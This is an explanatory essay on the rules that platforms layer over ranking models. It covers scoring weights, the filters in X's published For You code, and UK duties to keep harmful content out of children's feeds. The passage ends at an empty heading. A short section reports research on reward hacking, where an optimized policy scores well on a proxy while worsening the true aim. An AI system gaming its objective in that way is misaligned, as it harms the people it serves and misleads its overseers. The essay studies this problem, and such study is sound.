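# Why fairness, safety and product priorities are added on top of ranking models

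## What a ranking model is trained to predict, and what that leaves out

A ranking model is a statistical model that scores each candidate in a set, and a system then sorts the candidates by score. The candidates can be posts in a feed, web pages, advertisements, loan applicants or patients. Engineers train the model on past records to predict one outcome in those records, such as a click, a loan default or a medical bill. This outcome is the model's training target, or label.

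Operators, lawmakers and the public usually want more from a ranking than a good forecast of clicks or bills. They may want it to treat men and women equally or to keep violent videos away from children, and the operator may want its own products near the top. An omitted objective is an aim that someone has for the ranking but that the training target does not measure. Operators often pursue such an objective through an added rule, meaning any weight, filter, limit or re-ordering that they apply to the model's scores after it computes them. Whether an omitted objective has to be added this way depends on why the training target does not measure it.

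### The stages of a ranking system

Large platforms cannot run a computationally demanding model on every item they hold, so they select and order items in stages. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a guide for platforms and policymakers, distinguishes four stages. Moderation removes items that break the platform's policies. Candidate generation then picks a pool of plausible items from what may be billions, using computation light enough for that scale. Ranking gives each candidate a numeric score. Re-ranking reorders the scored list so that the list as a whole meets some further aim, such as stopping one source from filling the screen.

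The ranking stage usually has two steps. Models first predict several things about one viewer and one item, and a formula then combines the predictions into a single score. Commonly, the formula multiplies each prediction by a weight, a number people choose to set how much one predicted outcome or aim counts against another, and adds up the results. *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) cites leaked TikTok documents with a formula that adds the probabilities of a like, a comment and a play to the expected playing time, each multiplied by its own weight. X's For You feed also uses a weighted sum. Employees typically pick the weights from experiments, user surveys and their own judgement, and the choice can matter a great deal. When Facebook introduced emoji reactions, it gave each one five times the weight of an ordinary like. Internal evidence later tied the high weight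 on the angry reaction to more misinformation and toxicity.

Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, a public description updated in June 2026, gives a current example. The system gathers potential videos, uses a lightweight model to select roughly 10 to 100 of them, applies "integrity processes" against problematic content, makes its predictions and sorts the videos by score. Meta lists ten significant predictions. All ten concern engagement, meaning recorded user behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies and viewing time, and none concerns whether a video is true. Two of the predictions are whether a user will hide a video or ask for less of the same, so engagement data carry some information about what people dislike.

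Some newer designs merge the stages. *OneRec*, a system at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, replaces them with one model that generates recommendations directly, while *OneTrans-V2* (2026) keeps the stages but runs them as three tasks of a single shared model. In *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) still treat it as the common case for a generative model to pass hundreds of candidates to a separate ranker. They also found that the reward-based training engineers now use to tune such models can make them worse at supplying those candidates. The log holds only one next item per user, so this training can treat other plausible candidates as mistakes, including items that similar users went on to choose. On one set of Amazon reviews, tuning improved the model's first ten results, but the share of users whose actual next item appeared in its top 500 fell from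 52.84% to 47.69%. This matters for added rules because a rule at the end of the pipeline can only re-order or remove what the earlier stages passed along.

### Four posts and a number

Suppose four posts, A to D, are candidates for places in a feed. One model predicts the probability that the viewer will click on each post, and another predicts the probability that the post will harm the viewer. The operator can sort the posts by click probability alone, or by click probability minus 0.5 times harm probability.

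| Post | Click probability | Harm probability | Place by clicks | Clicks minus 0.5 × harm | New place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.05 | 4 |
| B | 0.25 | 0 | 2 | 0.25 | 1 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.15 | 2 |
| D | 0.10 | 0 | 4 | 0.10 | 3 |

Post A drops from first place to last because of the harm forecasts and the weight of 0.5 placed on them, neither of which is in the click data. A second model could learn to forecast harm if somebody collected labels for it. The weight means that one harm cancels half a click. Post A would stay first at any weight below 0.1, come second between 0.1 and 0.25, third between 0.25 and 0.4, and last above 0.4. Two operators with identical, perfect forecasts could therefore choose different weights, so that one ranks post A first and the other ranks it last, and more click data would not show which of them was right.

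The operator could also do the subtraction earlier, by training a single model on a label equal to the click minus half the harm. The 0.5 is then part of the training data instead of a rule added on top of the model. If the forecasts are accurate, this model produces the same order.

### Why correlation decides what comes for free

Across the four posts, click probability and harm probability have a correlation of about 0.7, which is why sorting by clicks put the most harmful post first. Sorting by predicted clicks helps another aim only to the extent that the two are positively correlated across the candidates. If they are uncorrelated, sorting serves the other aim as well as a random order would, and if they are negatively correlated, it does worse.

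Long experiments on social media have tested some of these correlations. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a workshop with people from seven large platforms. Engagement ranking is good at keeping users. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by 20% and 10%, respectively. But many participants had found that quality scores were negatively correlated with predicted engagement, in some cases strongly. The relation between quality and engagement can also depend on how long users are followed. Facebook once removed several quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month these users saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else.

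An operator that cares only about keeping its users therefore has a commercial reason to add quality terms, but this reason does not apply to every omitted objective. *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023) distinguishes low-quality content, which tends to drive users away eventually, from "sensitive" content such as nudity, abuse and hate speech, which often attracts clicks and keeps people coming back. A platform that wants to show less sensitive content has to accept some loss of engagement and retention, and ranking by a better forecast of retention would promote more of that content. Cunningham also warns that the correlation between quality and engagement is hard to infer from the posts users see. If a feed already demotes poor posts, only those with very high engagement reach users, so quality and engagement are negatively correlated among the posts shown even when they are uncorrelated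 in the full pool.

A correlation between two measures may also fail once a system is optimized heavily for one of them. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy as a measure that correlates with the true aim under ordinary behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy does worse on the true aim than the ordinary behaviour did. In the paper's traffic example, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes as long as people drive normally, but a policy trained to maximize average speed can leave commuters worse off.

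In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model what happens when an objective omits some of what its designer values, using a content feed as an example. The designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and total utility is the sum of the four. Because users' attention is finite, the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. An even split gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. Optimizing only revenue and engagement quality brings each of them to about 7.1 and the other two to zero, for a total of about 14. The paper's first theorem proves more generally that if the optimization converges, every attribute left out of the objective ends at its lowest possible value.

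The theorem requires attributes that compete for a fixed budget and an optimizer that runs to completion. On any given day, a ranking model is more constrained than that optimizer because it can only choose among existing posts. This constraint loosens over months as publishers adapt their posts to the ranking. According to a leaked Facebook document quoted by Milli, Pierson and Garg, European political parties felt that a change in the ranking had forced them to be more negative.

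The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a milder conflict between two measures in live tests. Kuaishou's engineers rewarded their model only for view-through rate. With 32 candidates per request, this training raised the model's gain in watch time over the company's older system from 1.62% to 3.17%, but increased its loss in the number of videos viewed from 4.18% to 9.87%. With 512 candidates, the training lowered watch time and raised the number of videos viewed, so both the size and direction of such side effects can depend on the rest of the pipeline.

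### Where an omitted objective can enter

People can add an omitted objective to a ranking at six points. The earliest is the label, as in the version of the four-post example where the model is trained on clicks minus half the harm.

A content rule can also go into the training loss, the quantity that training tries to minimize, or its counterpart, the reward, which training tries to raise. Kuaishou's engineers noticed that without filtering after the model, OneRec showed many more videos from "viral content farms", which repackage other people's clips. They set a maximum share for such videos and, above that share, multiplied the reward for them by a factor between 0 and 1. Exposure to these videos fell by 9.59%, while watch time and time in the app held steady. The *OneRec Technical Report* says this kind of control is unavailable in traditional systems, which seems too strong without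 a comparison against an ordinary weight or filter. Although the rule was part of training, people still chose the permitted share and the factor.

Engineers can use model selection to account for an omitted objective without changing how each model is trained. They train several candidates, measure each on the omitted objective as well as the target, and release the one with the best balance. Cunningham and colleagues describe how platforms set objectives at separate levels, from the company's headline goals, through launch decisions, to the terms in the scoring formula. A team can refuse to launch a model that raises clicks but lowers quality, even if no score includes a quality term.

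The remaining places to add priorities come after prediction. One is the score weights, such as the 0.5 in the example. Another is a filter, which removes a candidate whatever its score, so a limit of 0.3 on harm would remove post A even if its click probability were 0.99. *Exploring Tradeoffs in Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms* (Arcamona, Bartolo and colleagues, 2023) describes such a filter at Instagram, where some of the authors worked on policy. Instagram makes sensationalist or misleading posts ineligible for recommendation regardless of the engagement they attract. The last place is re-ranking, which works on the scored list as a whole. Fairness researchers have produced proofs and benchmarks about which of these places reduces accuracy least.

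### Five possible reasons for an omission

If an aim could go in at any of the six places, its absence from the training target needs an explanation. Five candidates are worth testing against actual systems:

1. No plentiful label exists for the aim.
2. The aim concerns the list and not any single item.
3. The law forbids the use of the information that the aim requires.
4. The rule changes faster than engineers retrain the model, or differs from country to country.
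5. The weight is a choice of values, which no model can learn as a fact.

These are hypotheses, and more than one can hold for the same system. Money or better methods might fix a shortage of labels, but no improvement in the data would remove a legal bar or settle a dispute over values.

### Scarce labels and the Retentive Relevance study

Platforms record engagement automatically, but they get survey answers only when users take the time to respond. Li, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* that Kuaishou shows a questionnaire on about 0.5% of video views and that users click on fewer than 2% of those questionnaires. That amounts to fewer than one answer per 10,000 views.

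*Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Meta, shows how an operator can apply a small number of survey answers to a whole feed. The researchers asked users of a large social media platform, right after a recommended video, how likely they were to come back for more posts like it. They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025. The answers contained information that was missing from the behavioural record. A model that used past behaviour to predict whether a user would return the next day was right 78% of the time, and adding that user's survey answer raised this to 83%. Two more familiar questions, whether the video was worth the user's time and whether it matched the user's interests, did not significantly improve the predictions.

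Since hardly anyone answers a survey on any given video, the team then trained a small model to guess the answer for every pair of user and video. It used "likely" and "very likely" as positive examples, "unlikely" and "very unlikely" as negative ones, and dropped the neutral replies. At the last ranking stage the guess adjusts the existing score:

final score = base score + boost − demotion

A video gets a fixed boost if the predicted probability of a positive answer is above 0.76. Below 0.38 it gets a demotion that grows with the distance from 0.38, so a video at 0.18 loses twice as much as one at 0.28. Between the two thresholds its score doesn't change. The researchers set the upper threshold for 80% precision and the lower one for 60%, which implies that about four in ten demotions apply to videos the viewer would have rated well. The sizes of the boost and the demotion are tunable,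 like the 0.5 above.

In a 14-day experiment, sessions per user rose by 0.030% (plus or minus 0.026), a gain barely distinguishable from zero. The fall in complaints was clearer, with reports of content down 1.36% and clicks on "not interested" down 2.6%. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that two weeks is too short to establish longer-term value to users. The aim they added also partly serves the company, which sells advertisers access to returning users.

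There is a statistical reason to give such a signal little weight. In the model of Milli, Pierson and Garg, if publishers do not try to game the ranking, the best weight on a behaviour is proportional to how faithfully it reflects what the user values and inversely proportional to the variance of its prediction. A signal three times as faithful as a click but with nine times the variance should get a third of the click's weight. Predictions of survey answers can be very noisy. One platform at the 2024 workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between its predictions and the real answers.

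An aim can be built into the model even when labels for it are scarce. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a similar survey model whose output feeds the final scoring formula and also serves as a training label for the models that gather candidates. At Kuaishou, Li and colleagues went further. They gave the questionnaire answers their own small set of parameters inside the ranking model, so that the much larger volume of behavioural data would not outweigh them, and added a loss term that pulls the main score towards the preferences in the answers. When the system serves videos, it uses only the main score, with no survey adjustment. In a seven-day test in two settings, satisfied answers rose by 0.929% and 0.531%, and time in the app also rose. A shortage of labels can therefore explain why ordinary training misses an aim, but at least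 for user satisfaction, it does not prove that the aim has to be an added rule.

### Lists, laws, changing rules and values

A list-level property, such as the share of women, belongs to a whole ranking or audience rather than to any single item. Suppose that posts B and C in the example come from the same author, and that the operator does not want one author in two neighbouring places. The order B, C, D, A then becomes B, D, C, A. Post C moves down only because B is in first place, so scoring each post separately could not have produced the swap. *DeGRe* (2026) makes the same distinction between ordinary ranking and re-ranking, which models the relations among the displayed items, and it surveys re-ranking models that learn these relations from data. A list-level aim therefore needs a step that takes the whole list as input, but engineers can train that step instead of writing it by hand.

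Discrimination law can also limit how a ranking system pursues fairness. A protected characteristic is a trait, such as race or sex, on which the law forbids discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of such a trait, and disparate impact means a neutral-looking practice that falls more heavily on a protected group without sufficient justification. Reducing disparate impact in a ranking can involve disparate treatment, because the most direct way to even out results between groups is to give members of one group extra points. Where the law forbids this, developers may be unable to add fairness on top of a model's scores. They may instead have to pursue it at a point where nobody's trait affects their own score, such as when choosing between finished models.

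Rules also change often and differ from place to place. Moehring and colleagues count more than 75 bills on social media algorithms in 35 American states in 2023 and 2024. More than a dozen became law, and many of those were then challenged in court. An operator that uses one model under many sets of rules therefore has a reason to keep the rules in filters, which engineers can switch by country without retraining the model. This reason is weaker for some systems. Kuaishou's ranking model, for example, learns continuously from new data, so there is little wait for the next training run. Even then, there are no examples labelled under a new rule when it is introduced.

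*From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2021) comes closest to learning from data how much weight each user behaviour should get. It treats "value to the user" as a hidden variable and estimates its probability from everything a user does with a tweet. On Twitter, the model learned that a retweet is stronger evidence of value than a reply, and a reply stronger than a click. The method still needs an "anchor", a behaviour whose relation to value the designer asserts. Milli, Belli and Hardt chose the "See less often" button and assumed that users do not value the tweets on which they press it. A different anchor would have given "value" a slightly different meaning, and the paper leaves the choice of anchor to the designer.

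## X's For You feed and the rules placed around its model

X, formerly Twitter, opens by default on a feed called For You, which mixes posts from accounts the user follows with posts from accounts the user does not. The company published a rewritten version of the feed's code in January 2026 and a fuller one on 15 May. In the README, the code's introductory file, X (2026) writes that it has eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" and now relies mainly on a model derived from Grok, xAI's language model. X still places rules around that model, as other platforms do with theirs.

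The pipeline in the same README, however, has ten filters before scoring, a weighted sum of fifteen predicted actions, two further adjustments to the score, and two filters after selection.

A feature here is an input that engineers design for a model, such as the number of likes a post received in the past hour. A heuristic is a handwritten rule of thumb. X's claim about features is more plausible than its claim about heuristics. Further down the README, X narrows the claim to features "for content relevance". In *xAI*, a close reading of the May code, Bessi (2026) found that the ranker receives only engagement histories and numerical codes for users, posts and authors. The code around the ranker still computes many designed quantities, including an estimate of how much the viewer's and the author's follow lists overlap. Bessi calls this "feature engineering in disguise".

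The phrase "most heuristics" compares the new system with the older one, so counting the remaining rules cannot refute the claim. Nobody outside X could confirm it in May either. When X published more code in August, a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* described the new codebase as roughly 10 to 15 times the size of the old one. At least one heuristic kept the same value. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) found that X's older repository, last updated in September 2025, multiplied the scores of posts from unfollowed accounts by a default of 0.75, and the August 2026 code also uses 0.75.

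### Filters before scoring

For each request, a component called Thunder fetches recent posts from accounts the user follows, while a system called Phoenix searches the rest of the platform. Phoenix represents the user and every post as lists of numbers and retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Ten filters then remove posts from the combined pool. Four prevent repetition by removing duplicates, repeated reposts, posts the user has already seen and posts already served in the session. Two apply the user's settings, removing posts with muted words and posts from blocked or muted accounts. The remaining four remove old posts, the user's own posts, paywalled posts the user cannot open and posts whose data failed to load.

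The filters for muted words and accounts suggest another reason for adding rules, beyond the five hypotheses above. Someone who mutes a word has given an instruction, and a filter applies it without exception. A model trained on behaviour could learn at most that this person seldom engages with posts containing the word, and it would still let one through if the predicted interest were high enough.

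### Fifteen predictions and their weights

The ranking model is a transformer, a neural network that relates the elements of a sequence to one another. It takes in the user's engagement history and the candidate posts, and for each post it estimates the probability of fifteen actions. Eleven are signs of interest, such as a like, a reply, a repost, a click or a follow. The other four are pressing "not interested", blocking the author, muting the author and reporting the post. A separate step then combines the estimates:

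Final Score = Σ (weight × P(action))

Likes, reposts and shares have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. The README lists fewer of these actions than the code does. After the January release, Bessi assumed the hand-tuned sum was gone, but in May counted 22 weighted actions. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a reading of the August code, counts about sixty.

X had not published the values of the weights in May, but it did so on 13 August. Antipov (2026) lists them in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a report on a Russian security news site. A predicted like counts 0.5, a repost 1, a follow 4, a reply 5 and a copied link 20. A block counts −31.2, "not interested" −43.2, a mute −58.8 and a report −234.

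The formula multiplies each weight by the probability that this particular viewer will act, and doesn't count reports or likes already received. Many readers divided the report weight, 234, by the like weight, 0.5, and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X added a correction to the code the next day. According to X, a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so at those averages the report term subtracts less than half of what the like term adds. X also says that a report affects ranking only if the post reached the person through the home feed, which makes it harder for a group to bury a post by sharing its link.

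Twitter had published a similar formula in March 2023. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* gives its weights as 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply, and *X just open sourced its algorithm* gives about −369 for a report. The table applies the 2023 and August 2026 weights for these three actions to the same invented predictions.

| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | P(report) | Score, 2023 weights | Score, August 2026 weights |
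|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joke | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| News link | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| Angry argument | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.0005 | 0.38 | 0.11 |

The argument ranks first with the 2023 weights and last with the August 2026 weights, even though the forecasts about the viewer are identical. It drops because replies have a lower weight. The penalty for reports also became smaller, which on its own would have raised the argument's score. The table shows only what the weights can do and does not reconstruct either feed, because the real models of 2023 and 2026 differ.

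X has kept adjusting the weights. Mick, a practitioner who reads each release, reports in the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight on "not interested" had gone from −43.2 to −55.72 in four steps by early December 2026. The weight on a like had also risen, from 0.5 to 0.708, and only the proportions between weights affect the order of posts. The penalty for "not interested" therefore shrank from the equivalent of 86 likes in August to 79 in December, although Mick presents the change as a harsher penalty. Over the same period, the value of a copied link fell from 40 likes to 28.

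Some weights depend on who wrote the post. In the August code, an original post gets a reply weight of 20 instead of 5 if the viewer and author follow each other. The higher weight helps the post only to the extent that the model predicts the viewer will reply. Rewarding predicted replies also gives authors a reason to try to provoke them, so in November X added labels for posts that seem to push people to reply, share or click. According to X's description, predicted replies do not count for a post with the reply label. Mick found that the December code looks up these labels for the top 200 posts in each feed, but the last switch inside the ranking is not public, so outsiders cannot confirm that this rule is active.

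### Scoring each post alone

X's transformer can use the viewer's history to score each candidate post, but not the other candidates in the batch, so a post gets the same score whichever posts are in the batch with it. Without this restriction, the candidates would normally influence one another's scores.

This makes the scores consistent and safe to store. In the August code, the server keeps up to 750 positively scored candidates for three minutes. If the user refreshes the feed in that time and at least 500 of those candidates are still available, the server skips retrieval and scoring and builds the new feed from the stored scores. If each score depended on the rest of the batch, removing the posts the user had just seen could make the remaining scores out of date.

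The cost is that the scores cannot take account of list-level properties such as variety of authors. If a viewer's favourite author posts eight times in a morning, all eight posts can get high scores. X therefore reduces the scores of repeated authors after the weighted sum. An author's first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75% and the fourth about 34%, with a floor of 25%. These figures fit the formula

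multiplier = 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ᵏ

where *k* is the number of posts by the same author that come before. Suppose one author has four posts with scores of 1.00, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70, and two other authors have one post each, at 0.60 and 0.50. By score alone, the first author takes the top four places. The rule cuts that author's second post to 0.56, the third to 0.35 and the fourth to 0.24, so the other two authors move up to second and fourth place.

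The server also keeps only the highest-scoring post when several from one conversation remain on the list. Another step uses a determinantal point process, a method for choosing a set of items that score well and differ from one another. X sets the balance between score and variety at 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that only the score counts. Bessi described this step as experimental in May, and by August it was part of the published ranking chain.

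X needs these rules partly because it chose a model with reusable scores instead of one that takes the whole list as input.

### Strangers and new authors

X multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow by 0.75, so such a post needs a score a third higher to match an original post from a followed account. In the August code, the same multiplier applies to replies and reposts from followed accounts, and only their original posts are exempt. A separate multiplier of 0.00001 for brand-new users would fill their feeds almost entirely with posts from accounts they follow, but X has it switched off.

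Another rule works in the opposite direction. The system can lift one recent post towards places 15 and 16, chosen from those with fewer than 1,000 views by authors with fewer than 1,000 followers. This makes statistical sense because a model trained on past engagement has little evidence about an author whom hardly anyone has seen, and the feed can collect that evidence only by showing the post to people. According to Mick, the follower limit was 50,000 by December, and X tried such posts only on people who read the language they were written in.

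### The visibility filter

The last filter listed in the README removes deleted posts and posts that count as spam, violence or gore. In the August code, it runs after the server has selected 50 posts. The user gets 35 of them, so the other 15 can replace any that the filter removes.

The filter uses labels attached to the post, whatever the viewer's tastes. The negative weights on blocks and reports cannot replace it, because their effect depends on what each viewer is likely to do. A person who enjoys gory videos is unlikely to report them, so a gory video could score very well for that viewer.

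Many of the labels come from Grox, a separate set of classifiers that X added to the public code in May. Grox checks for spam and policy violations and transcribes speech in videos. Bessi argues that a ranker trained to predict likes cannot also decide what counts as spam, so X trains other models on other labels. These models learn to judge content, as the ranker learns to predict engagement, but people write the rules for what happens to a post with a given label.

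X deliberately skips 26 of these checks for posts from authors the user follows. One of the skipped checks uses a label from a spam classifier tuned to catch as much spam as possible, which also causes more false alarms. X accepts those errors when it recommends a stranger's post, but not when the user has chosen to see the author. The same post can therefore reach an author's followers and never appear in anyone else's recommendations. Since August, users in a trial have been able to download a summary of the labels on their own accounts and posts.

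One filter in the August code exists only for Brazil's 2026 elections, and its programmers quoted the relevant statute in a comment above it. The filter fits the hypothesis that operators keep national and temporary rules outside the model. A later section covers platforms' duties under European and British law.

### Advertisements and other inserted items

Advertisements come from a separate source, and code called a blender places them in the feed without the ranking model scoring them against posts. The May release contained two blenders. One keeps the ranked posts in order and inserts an advertisement only where neither neighbouring post has a medium-risk safety label. The other separates safe posts from unsafe ones, places each advertisement between two safe posts and spreads the remaining posts around these groups. This second blender can therefore change the order of posts after the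 model has ranked them. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* identifies it as the default in August.

Here the risk labels are used to keep advertisements away from risky posts, which is a different purpose from the one they serve in the visibility filter. A medium-risk post stays in the feed but is kept away from advertisements. A harmless post that quotes a risky one gets the riskier post's label. Advertisers can also name accounts and words that they do not want next to their advertisements.

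Other items have fixed positions that don't depend on predicted clicks on posts. Prompts from X go at the top of the feed, account suggestions go sixth, and a survey, when there is one, goes twelfth.

### The rules by purpose

The table groups the main rules by their primary aim. It leaves out the filter for posts whose data failed to load, because that filter is purely technical.

| Purpose | Before scoring | In the score | After ranking |
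|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | None in the README | Negative weight on reports | Visibility filter, Brazilian election filter |
| User choice | Muted words, blocked and muted accounts | Negative weights on blocks, mutes and "not interested" | Lighter checks for followed authors |
| Variety | Duplicates, posts already seen or served | Reduction for repeated authors, similarity step | One post per conversation |
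| Product priority | Age limit, own posts, paywalled posts | Positive weights, discount for strangers, lift for new authors, bonus for mutual follows | Advertisements, account suggestions, prompts, surveys |

Some placements are debatable. The negative weight on blocks relies on the model's prediction of what the user would choose, whereas the filter for blocked accounts follows a choice the user has made. The discount on strangers' posts respects the user's decision to follow certain people, but X decided that it should remove a quarter of the score. I would put the positive weights under product priority for a similar reason. A copied link may well be a sign that someone valued a post, but it can also bring new visitors to X, and the formula does not distinguish the two.

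### What X has not published

The May release included a small trained model, about 3 gigabytes, that lets anyone run the pipeline on a sample of posts about sport. In August X added the code that trains and serves the production model, but not its learned parameters. According to *What's missing*, a guide to the August code, X also held back the advertising auction, Grox's prompts and several severity cut-offs, which the public files replace with the placeholder 9.99. Outsiders can therefore see that the filter drops posts labelled as spam, but not exactly how a post gets that label or how often it is wrong.

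The missing parameters matter because a preference can move from a readable rule into a model. CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* described the 2023 release as "highly redacted, incomplete", but the released code still showed a boost for accounts that had bought a blue checkmark. It multiplied their posts' scores by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for everyone else. Bekavac and Mayer found that these boosts no longer ran in the 2025 code, but that the checkmark was still an input to a ranking model X kept private. The checkmark could therefore raise or lower a post's score by an amount that nobody outside X could determine. The 2026 ranker receives a numerical code for each author, so it could learn to favour particular accounts without a written rule that names them.

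Published code is also not proof of what X's servers run. Bekavac and Mayer acknowledge this limit in their own audit, and it applies equally to the 2026 releases. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Elon Musk, X's owner, promised to open the entire codebase after a security review and to invite outsiders to check that it matches the running system. Without such a check, the weights above can be treated only as a published configuration. Some of X's settings also vary between experimental groups of users.

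## Legal duties to keep harmful content out of children's feeds

X's code includes a Brazilian election filter because of a statute, and British law now requires much broader rules of the same kind. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, platforms that children are likely to use must protect them from several kinds of content, much of which is legal for adults to see. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, enforces these duties and has published codes describing how recommender systems, which select and rank the content in a feed, can meet them.

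Ofcom's *Investigation into TikTok’s compliance with duties to protect children* (2026) sets out the main duties, which took effect on 25 July 2025. Platforms must use "proportionate systems and processes" designed to prevent children of any age from encountering the most harmful category of content. They must also protect age groups at risk from other harmful content.

### What the British code asks of a feed

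The Act creates three categories of harmful content. The law firm Pinsent Masons gives examples of the first two, and Ofcom's *The causes and impacts of online harms to children* defines the kinds of content in the third.

| Category | Kinds of content | Treatment in a child's feed |
|---|---|---|
| Primary priority | Pornography, suicide, self-injury, eating disorders | Exclude |
| Priority | Violence, abuse and hatred, bullying, harmful substances, dangerous stunts | Exclude or make less prominent |
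| Non-designated | Stigma about bodies, promotion of depression and despair | Exclude or make less prominent, if the platform's risk assessment identified the kind |

Ofcom's *Protection of Children Code of Practice for user-to-user services* asks platforms to exclude content "indicated potentially to be primary priority content" from children's feeds, judging by "relevant available information". The word "potentially" means that platforms should remove a post from these feeds before anyone has decided that it belongs in the category. The post can return if moderators review and clear it. *Online platforms can expect focus on algorithms under UK child safety codes* (Figueiredo, 2025) identifies the tighter recommender measures as a major change from the draft, because platforms have to look beyond content that someone has already flagged.

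Priority and non-designated content should be "excluded from, or given a low degree of prominence in" children's feeds. The platform chooses which to do based on its own assessment of the risks to different age groups, and the measure sets no figure for how far to demote a post. The measure does not apply if the only risk is from bullying content.

Ofcom classed the two non-designated kinds of content as harmful particularly because of their effect on children who see them in high volumes. The harm therefore depends on the whole list of items a child is shown, since thirty gloomy videos in an evening may do a good deal of harm even though one may do none. Some children do see harmful content repeatedly. In a survey that Revealing Reality (2025) published, 27% of the children who had seen content promoting suicide in the past week had seen it ten or more times on at least one platform. A limit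 per session would directly reduce how much of such content a child sees, whereas demoting each post does so only indirectly.

Under the code, large services with at least two of these risks should also let children give negative feedback on recommended posts. The platform should then remove that post from the child's feed and make similar posts less likely to appear. Removing the post requires a filter, while a negative weight, like the one X puts on a predicted "not interested" response, can demote similar posts. Other users must not be able to see who gave the feedback or how many people did.

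All three measures apply to each British user unless the platform has established through "highly effective" age assurance that the user is an adult. The law treats platforms that follow the code as complying with their duties. Other platforms may use alternative measures if they keep a record of how these meet the duties.

### Why an engagement model does not meet the duties by itself

Data on completed views does not show whether a video promotes an eating disorder or describes recovery from one, and both kinds of video can attract the same viewers. The law distinguishes between them. The Online Safety Act requires Ofcom to publish examples of what it does and does not consider to be primary priority and priority content, and these appear in its *Guidance on content harmful to children*. Engineers can have people label posts using that guidance and train a separate classifier on the labels.

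A post that a platform can legally recommend to a 30-year-old may have to stay out of a 13-year-old's feed. If a 13-year-old keeps watching videos about hopelessness, a model that predicts engagement more accurately could make compliance worse by ranking more of them highly.

The duties cover a service only as it affects users in the United Kingdom. The categories of harmful content can also change. In October 2026 Ofcom recommended moving body stigma and depression content into the priority category, according to EconoTimes' *Ofcom Finds No Significant Change in UK Children's Exposure to Harmful Content* (2026). A platform can make such a change more easily in a filter than in the ranking model.

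Engineers can still train a ranker on age, country and policy labels. But the penalty for content farms in Kuaishou's reward reduced their exposure by less than a tenth, and a legal duty to exclude content requires far more. A filter meets that duty more reliably, as long as the classifier assigns the labels correctly.

### A post's path from classifier to feed

In a hypothetical example, someone uploads a video in which a teenager talks about skipping meals. A classifier examines the pictures, caption and speech, and estimates a probability of 0.35 that the video is eating disorder content and 0.60 that it is body stigma content. The platform's thresholds are 0.20 for the first label and 0.50 for the second, so the video gets both labels.

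The filter's effect depends on the viewer. If the platform has not established the age of a viewer in Leeds, the filter removes the video from their feed. A verified adult in Leeds may see it in its usual place, and for a viewer in Lyon the platform applies its French settings. X's visibility filter also acts on such labels.

A moderator then watches the video and decides that it describes recovery but does stigmatize certain bodies. The platform lifts the exclusion but keeps the second label. If it multiplies the scores of such posts by 0.1, a video with a score of 0.80 falls to 0.08. When hundreds of candidates compete for a few dozen places, a demotion this large effectively removes the video from the feed.

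The thresholds are choices about which mistakes to tolerate. Let *p* be the probability that a post is harmful, *M* the cost of showing a harmful post and *W* the cost of hiding a harmless one. Showing the post has an expected cost of *pM*, and hiding it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*W*. Hiding is the cheaper option when

p > W / (W + M)

The threshold is 0.20 if showing a harmful post is four times as bad as hiding a harmless one, and 0.10 if it is nine times as bad. The word "potentially" in the code suggests a low threshold but doesn't specify one.

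### What the errors add up to

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 posts are harmful. A classifier catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,900.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

Only 31% of the flagged posts are harmful, even though the classifier catches 90% of harmful posts and clears 98% of harmless ones. Harmless posts are so much more common that the 2% flagged by mistake outnumber the harmful posts caught. If only 10 of the 10,000 posts were harmful, the same classifier would catch 9 and wrongly flag about 200, so about 4% of its flags would be correct.

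A higher threshold might catch 60 of the 100 harmful posts and wrongly flag 20 others. Three quarters of the flags would then be correct, but 40 harmful posts would stay in the feed instead of 10. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while a better classifier can reduce both at once.

Mistakes about age also let harmful content through. If a platform mistakes one child in five for an adult and filters only the other children's feeds, a classifier that catches 90% of harmful posts blocks only 72% of those that would have reached children. Ofcom cites evidence that models which infer age from other signals, such as those TikTok uses, may have failed to identify a significant proportion of children.

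### The free-expression objection

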